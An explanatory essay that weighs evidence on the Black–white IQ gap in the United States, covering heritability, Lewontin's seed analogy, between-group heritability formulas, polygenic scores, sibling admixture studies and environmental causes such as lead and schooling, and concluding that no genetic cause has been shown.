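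The gap has changed over time. In 2006 William Dickens and James Flynn compared the samples that publishers used to set norms for four major tests, and found that Black Americans had gained between 4 and 7 points on white Americans from 1972 to 2002. The psychologists Philippe Rushton and Arthur Jensen objected to the choice of tests and maintained that the gap had hardly narrowed.

The gap has changed more on school tests. Since the early 1970s the US government has given national samples of pupils nearly the same reading and mathematics tests, scored on a 500-point scale. Among 17-year-olds, the reading gap fell from 53 points in 1971 to 20 in 1988, and was 26 in 2012. Among 13-year-olds, the mathematics gap fell from 46 points in 1973 to 24 in 1986, but was back to 42 by 2023. The genes of a large population hardly change in 15 years, so swings this fast must have other causes, such as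 schooling or living conditions. The swings do not show what causes the remaining gap.

### What the tests measure

A gap in scores could arise without any gap in ability if the questions were unfair to one group. Psychologists check for this by testing for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability get the same scores on average, whichever group they belong to. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* describes an experiment on whether such checks work. Some participants answered questions about the meaning of life, while others answered questions about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. The check detected that the two sets of answers did not measure the same thing.

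Major IQ tests have usually come close to passing checks for measurement bias between Black and white Americans. The scores also predict school grades and job performance in both groups, and do not generally underestimate how well Black Americans will do.

This still leaves open what the tests measure. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that psychologists used circular reasoning to define intelligence, build the tests and validate them. For example, they wanted scores to agree with teachers' judgements, then took that agreement as evidence that the tests worked. Early thermometers were poor instruments too, but physicists improved them as their understanding of heat improved, whereas the most popular IQ tests have changed little in a century.

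Akbay's criticism limits what anyone can infer from a test score, but the gap in scores remains. Even if a test measured only a mixture of schooling, vocabulary and practice at puzzles, two groups could really differ in that mixture, and the difference would matter to anyone whose school or employer relied on the test.

### Heritability and Lewontin's seeds

The case for a genetic cause usually starts from heritability. This is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population in one range of environments, that is statistically attributable to genetic variation:

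h² = genetic variance / total variance

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. If IQ scores correlate at 0.8 in identical pairs and 0.5 in fraternal pairs, a simple estimate of heritability is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 60 per cent. Block considers 60 per cent reasonable for white people in the United States and northern Europe, although he cites estimates from under 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in older Swedish adults.

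Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences between people, not how far genes determine the trait. Genes give almost everyone five fingers on each hand, but the number of fingers has low heritability because most people with fewer lost them in accidents or through problems before birth. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it was associated with having two X chromosomes.

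In 1969 Jensen argued that genes were probably "strongly implicated" in the Black–white gap, citing the high heritability of IQ as part of his case. In reply, the geneticist Richard Lewontin in 1970 imagined sowing one handful of genetically varied seed corn in uniformly rich soil and another from the same bag in uniformly poor soil. All the plants within a plot grow in the same conditions, so their differences in height are entirely genetic and heritability is 100 per cent. But the plants in poor soil are shorter on average, entirely because of their environment. Block adds that the stunted plants could even have had the better genes for height.

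### A formula that needs the answer first

The behaviour geneticist John DeFries thought Lewontin had picked extreme cases. He used a quantity called between-group heritability, h²<sub>B</sub>, which is meant to express how far genes account for a difference between groups. Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, give his formula as

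h²<sub>B</sub> ≈ h²<sub>W</sub> × (1 − t)r / [(1 − r)t]

Here h²<sub>W</sub> is the heritability within groups, t is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between the groups, and r is the share of the genetic variation that lies between them. Warne (2021) argued in *Between-Group Mean Differences in Intelligence in the United States* that the mere existence of this equation proves Lewontin wrong.

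Researchers can measure t. For two groups of equal size whose averages are one standard deviation apart, it is 20 per cent, so (1 − t)/t is 4. With a heritability of 60 per cent within groups, the formula becomes

h²<sub>B</sub> = 0.6 × 4 × r / (1 − r) = 2.4r / (1 − r)

The result is zero if r is zero, 27 per cent if r is 10 per cent, 60 per cent if r is 20 per cent and 100 per cent if r is about 29 per cent. The result depends on r, and r depends on the disputed question of how much the groups differ genetically. Nobody can measure r without raising members of both groups in the same conditions.

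The heritability within groups also cancels out. Let δ<sub>G</sub> be the average genetic difference between two groups and δ<sub>E</sub> the average environmental difference, both in IQ points. Then, as Schraiber and Edge show,

h²<sub>B</sub> = δ<sub>G</sub>² / (δ<sub>G</sub> + δ<sub>E</sub>)²

Suppose genes account for 5 points of a 15-point gap between two groups. The share of genetic variance that lies between the groups (r) is then 4.4 per cent if heritability within groups is 60 per cent, and 8.5 per cent if it is 30 per cent. In both cases, the share of between-group variance due to genes (h²<sub>B</sub>) is 25/225, or 11 per cent.

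The table applies the second formula to a gap of 15 points. A minus sign means that the lower-scoring group has the genetic advantage.

| Genetic difference | Environmental difference | Between-group heritability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 0 per cent |
| 5 | 10 | 11 per cent |
| −5 | 20 | 11 per cent |
| 15 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| −15 | 30 | 100 per cent |

So even someone who somehow knew the between-group heritability could not tell which group had the genetic advantage.

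Fuerst and Warne, in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, call the title of Schraiber and Edge's paper misleading. The journal that had published the paper declined to print their reply. But Schraiber and Edge claim less in the paper than in its title. They argue that nothing can be inferred from heritability within groups about the difference between them without further information or assumptions. The disagreement is therefore about which information or assumptions can be added.

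### Jensen's argument in two steps

Sesardic (2000), in *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science*, argues that Lewontin and the philosophers who followed him refuted an argument Jensen never made. Jensen had written that heritability within groups could not by itself establish a genetic difference between them. He used heritability within groups to work out how strong an environmental explanation would have to be, then argued from other data that no environmental explanation was strong enough.

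If heritability is 60 per cent, the environment accounts for the other 40 per cent of the variance within each group. The environmental part of IQ then has a standard deviation of

15 × √0.4 ≈ 9.5 points

To produce a 15-point gap, the average environment of Black Americans would have to be 15/9.5, or 1.58, of these standard deviations worse than that of white Americans. That would put it at about the sixth percentile of white environments. With a heritability of 80 per cent the difference would have to be 2.24 standard deviations. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, in their 1994 book *The Bell Curve*, thought that even the sixth percentile was implausible. (For a gap of 10 points, the same calculation gives the 15th percentile.)

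An environmental explanation could avoid this calculation if it involved something that affects everyone in one group and nobody in the other, like Lewontin's poor soil. Jensen called this an X-factor. Sesardic quotes Flynn, an opponent of genetic explanations, who objected to treating racism as an X-factor, saying that racism is not "some magic force that operates without a chain of causality". It does harm through effects such as poverty and lack of confidence, and these vary within both groups.

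Sesardic takes no side on the cause of the gap, and he is right that Lewontin's seed analogy does not refute Jensen's actual argument. Jensen's argument is weak in its second step, which resembles the no-alternatives argument for string theory. Failing to find an environmental explanation is strong evidence against one only if researchers understand environmental influences on IQ well enough that they would probably have found it if it existed.

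A rise in Dutch test scores suggests that failing to find an environmental cause for the 15-point IQ gap between Black and white Americans is weak evidence that the gap is genetic. Among Dutch 18-year-olds called up for military service, the average score rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, much too fast for genes to be the cause. In the 1990s, Block described the cause as unknown. By the calculation Herrnstein and Murray used, 99 per cent of the 1982 group must have had a better environment for IQ than the average member of the 1952 group. A large environmental difference can therefore affect scores even when researchers can't explain it.

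Hereditarians answer that the rise in scores between generations is unlike the Black–white gap. Generational gains often fail tests of measurement invariance, so they may partly reflect familiarity with certain kinds of puzzle. This makes the Dutch rise a poor model for the gap, but it still shows that something nobody had identified can strongly influence scores.

### Red hair and the meaning of "genetic"

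The calculation also assumes that genes do not affect IQ through the environment. Block imagines a society that regularly beats red-haired children over the head. Identical twins share their hair colour, so the beatings make their IQs more alike, and a twin study would count the damage as genetic even though stopping the beatings would prevent it. Block argues that nobody knows how much of the measured heritability of IQ is indirect in this way. Some of it could arise from how adults respond to a child's looks or confidence.

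The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer doubts that the hereditarian claim is clear enough to test. In his 2007 Cato Unbound essay *Race and IQ*, he asks what it would mean for a difference between groups to be innate. If it means that the difference would appear in every imaginable environment, nobody could know whether a difference is innate. If it means only that the difference would appear in a wide range of environments, the question is whether the gap is more like skin colour, which differs between groups almost everywhere, or more like success in popular music, which depends on a particular history.

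He adds in *Origin of Race Differences in Intelligence is Not a Scientific Question* that behaviour geneticists have a worked-out theory of differences between individuals, which implies, for instance, that identical twins should be more alike than fraternal twins. He knows of no comparable theory for dividing a gap between groups into genetic and environmental parts.

Turkheimer is right that hereditarians lack the decisive experiment, but the question is not meaningless. The genetic difference in Schraiber and Edge's formula has a clear meaning for corn, and a plant breeder can measure it by growing both groups in one field. The equivalent for people would be raising both groups in the same conditions, which nobody can do, partly because other people will still treat a Black child adopted into a white family as Black. Turkheimer and two colleagues conceded in 2025 that finding a gene with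 a general, measurable effect on intelligence would take hereditarians "halfway there". Hereditarians would then have to show that the gene was more common in one group.

### Warne's evidence

Warne offers five lines of evidence that the gap is partly genetic, while accepting that the data are not fully conclusive. One is DeFries's formula, which cannot show this. Another is that the gap tends to be larger on tests that correlate more strongly with g, the general factor psychologists extract from results on many kinds of mental test. Hereditarians point out that scores on these tests also tend to be more heritable. But Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues reported in 2013 that the tests with more heritable scores also depended more on culture, as vocabulary tests do. Either genetic or cultural causes could therefore produce the pattern.

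Warne also cites measurement invariance. If the tests measure the same abilities in both groups, the gap probably reflects a difference in those abilities and not a few unfair questions. That counts against one kind of environmental explanation, but not against poor schooling or lead poisoning, which would lower the abilities themselves.

His other two lines of evidence use DNA. One relies on polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants found in genome-wide scans. These scores can be informative within one population but are unreliable for comparing populations. Most of the people scanned have had European ancestry. The variants that scans identify usually just lie near the ones that affect the trait, and how often the two occur together differs between populations. Scans of Europeans also miss variants that are common only in other populations.

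Height shows how misleading the comparisons can be. In 2017 Alicia Martin and colleagues found that genetic scores based on European data implied that West Africans should be considerably shorter than Europeans, which they are not. In 2019 two teams found that most of a supposed genetic difference in height between northern and southern Europeans disappeared in data with better control for ancestry.

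Even an accurate polygenic score would not explain a gap by itself. Rosenberg, Edge and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*, show that environmental differences can make the gap in a trait differ from the gap in its genetic component. *The Bell Curve Revisited* used polygenic scores to test some of Herrnstein and Murray's claims, but left out those about race because the scores do not allow unbiased comparisons between people of different continental ancestries.

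Polygenic scores can also reflect family circumstances. The blog post *No, heritability will not tell you anything about education policy* cites a meta-analysis in which only about 30 per cent of the scores' predictive power for educational attainment came directly from people's own genes. The share seems to be much larger for cognitive tests.

### Comparing ancestry within families

The last of Warne's five lines of evidence comes from admixture studies. Black Americans have between a fifth and a quarter European ancestry on average, but the share varies widely between individuals. *Admixture Regression, Cognitive Ability, and Educational Attainment* (Shibaev and Fuerst, 2026), which advocates the method, uses this variation to test whether outcomes vary with ancestry among people who identify with the same racial group. Hereditarians cite studies in which people with more European ancestry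 scored higher.

Schraiber and Edge show why this does not separate the causes. If people's environments also improve steadily with their share of European ancestry, perhaps because they have lighter skin or their families have more money, the measured slope is δ<sub>G</sub> + δ<sub>E</sub>, the same sum as before.

Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they have the same parents but inherit slightly different amounts of each ancestry by chance. Wang, Berumen and colleagues (2026), in *Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population*, studied 17,627 families in Mexico City. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between entirely Indigenous American ancestry and entirely European ancestry.

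| Trait | Effect among unrelated people | Effect within families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | −1.98 | −1.51 |
| Educational attainment | −2.03 | Close to zero |

Among unrelated people, Indigenous ancestry was about as strongly associated with less education as with being shorter. Within families, most of the association with height remained, and the researchers also found an effect on type 2 diabetes. The association with education disappeared within families, and the researchers attributed it to environmental causes or confounding.

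An admixture study of unrelated people could therefore have suggested a large genetic effect on education for which the sibling comparison found no evidence. However, the sibling comparison is not direct evidence about Black Americans or test scores. It could also have missed a small effect on education, because siblings differ so little in ancestry. In Mexico City, the share of Indigenous ancestry varied within families by a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. If replacing all of one ancestry with another changed IQ by 15 points, a 2-percentage-point difference in ancestry would change it by 0.3 points. No study of comparable size has made this sibling comparison with IQ scores in African American families.

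In *Ancestry and Education*, Turkheimer warns that finding an effect within families would not settle the matter either. If a society mistreated red-haired children, they would do worse than their siblings. Skin colour could work the same way, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Turkheimer says he would want a mechanism, such as a genetic variant that affects the growth of nerve cells and has large, consistent effects in rich and poor people around the world.

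A reply, *What we talk about when we talk about "ancestry"*, objects that the mistreatment in this example is not a confounder. The genes cause red hair, which provokes the beatings, so the beatings are a step between the genes and the outcome. The objection is correct, and it makes the mechanism more important, because a sibling study could show that the genes make a difference but not whether to change how people treat red-haired children or look for a medical treatment.

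Another point in the reply is that ancestry within a group can be a poor guide to differences between groups. If only the less advantaged members of one group marry into another, for example, their descendants' DNA will not be representative of the first group.

### What researchers conclude

In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association reported that the test-score gap did not result from any obvious bias in the tests and did not simply reflect differences in income and social class. It found little direct support for explanations based on culture or caste and none for a genetic explanation, and it concluded that nobody knew the cause.

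More recent statements reject the genetic explanation more firmly. Bird, Jackson and Winston (2024), in *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology*, describe a strong scientific consensus against the claim that evolved genetic differences between races are important in explaining differences in cognitive ability. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* finds no scientific evidence of substantial genetic differences in intelligence between races. Researchers have found no gene with a large effect on intelligence that differs in frequency between racial groups. If many genes with small effects are involved, chance changes in their frequencies would be unlikely to consistently favour one group. Rosenberg and colleagues also expect genetic differences between populations to be small for traits that natural selection has not affected.

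Opinion was once more divided, at least among psychologists. Sesardic cites a survey published in 1988 in which 53 per cent of the experts who felt qualified to answer thought the gap was partly genetic. The others said it was entirely environmental or that the data were insufficient. The survey covered mainly psychologists and education specialists, and it predates every genome-wide scan.

The lack of evidence for a genetic cause does not prove that the groups have exactly the same genetic average. With thousands of variants involved, any two large populations probably differ at least slightly on almost any trait, but the difference could favour either of them. Warne claims that genes cause more than zero per cent of the gap. To support that, he would have to show that the genetic difference runs in the same direction as the gap, not just that one exists. Turkheimer objects that framing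 the claim this way requires opponents to prove that the genetic contribution is exactly zero, which nobody can do.

### Environmental explanations need evidence too

The view that racism or poverty causes the gap is also a causal claim. Supporting it requires showing which conditions lower test scores, how large their effects are, and how much those conditions differ between Black and white Americans.

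Researchers can do all of this for lead, which damages the developing brain. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled records of 1,333 children and estimated that IQ falls by 2.70 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the lead level in the blood. In the late 1970s, young Black children in the United States had about 21 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood on average, and young white children about 15. The expected difference in IQ is

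2.70 × ln(21/15) ≈ 0.9 points

Lead was therefore probably a real cause of the gap, but a small one. The difference in exposure has shrunk since then.

Schooling has larger effects. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people, including some studies of law changes that had kept pupils at school longer. They estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. For much of the 20th century, Southern states gave Black children shorter school terms and worse schools. In 2011 Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder examined a programme that had built nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. Children who lived near one stayed at school longer, and as adults they scored higher on army tests. This is good evidence that unequal schooling contributed to the gap at the time. It is weaker evidence about today's gap, because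 the groups' years of schooling are now much closer.

Adoption studies test the effect of a whole upbringing. In the largest, from Minnesota, white adoptees scored higher on average than adoptees with one Black and one white parent. Hereditarians see this as evidence of a genetic cause. *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees* disputes this, arguing that most of the Black adoptees' disadvantage disappears after accounting for the children who dropped out and considering other studies. In 1986 Elsie Moore compared 46 adopted Black children and found an average IQ of 117 among those in white middle-class families and 104 among those in Black middle-class families. Since other people would have seen both groups as Black, the difference suggests that some feature of the homes or neighbourhoods mattered, but the sample was small and the children were not randomly assigned to families.

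The anthropologist John Ogbu, whom Block cites, looked for the same pattern in other countries and reported that children of minorities whose societies treat them as a lower caste score 10 to 15 points below the majority. One such minority, the Buraku of Japan, has the same ancestry as other Japanese. Buraku who emigrated to the United States appeared to do at least as well at school and work as other Japanese there. This would be strong evidence that low status can produce a gap as large as the American one, but the data are thin and people who emigrate may be unusual. The biologist Brian Johnson likewise argues that gaps this large often occur within a single racial group.

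Like the candidate genes for depression, some popular environmental mechanisms have found little support in large studies. One is stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. A 2018 study of 2,064 Dutch pupils found no such effect on girls' mathematics scores. The best-known experiment with Black students adjusted for their earlier test scores, so it could not show that stereotype threat explains the ordinary gap. In another American trial, low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month from their child's birth. After four years, the children in the two groups showed no clear difference in language or thinking skills. The trial tested only one sum of money, so it does not rule out effects from other aspects of poverty.

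Researchers often find that the gap narrows when they compare children from families with similar incomes. Hereditarians fairly object that parents' incomes may partly reflect genes, so these comparisons cannot separate genetic from environmental causes. Genetic studies also do not show which environments matter. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) found no systematic pattern across school systems or ages in how much the environment affects genetic predictions, and calls explanations of its influence speculative.

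The evidence on schooling and lead shows that environmental differences have caused part of the gap. No one has yet identified causes whose measured effects add up to the whole gap.

### Gravity had no mechanism either

A defender of research on racial gaps could point out that physicists accepted gravity long before anyone knew how it worked. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the lack of a full explanation to deny that average scores differ. Psychologists are right to accept the measured gap, just as astronomers were right to accept the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit before they could explain it.

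But they accepted the law, not an account of its cause. The equivalent here is the statement that certain groups had certain average scores on certain tests in certain years. The claims that the gap is partly genetic and that it is due to racism both go beyond that statement, as Huygens's invisible fluid went beyond the orbits. Each needs evidence of its own, which the history of gravity does not provide.

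The gap is also much less constant than Newton's law, since the reading gap among American 17-year-olds fell by more than half in 17 years. It is far more open to confounding too, because race in the United States is correlated with ancestry, income, schooling, neighbourhood and how other people treat a person, and any of these might affect a score.

A large study of siblings in African American families could test the genetic explanation, much as measuring the Earth's shape tested universal attraction. If siblings with more African ancestry scored the same as those with less, as was found for education in Mexico City, the genetic explanation would lose much of its support. If they scored lower, researchers would still need to know the mechanism to tell whether the genes affected the brain or only how people treat a darker-skinned child.
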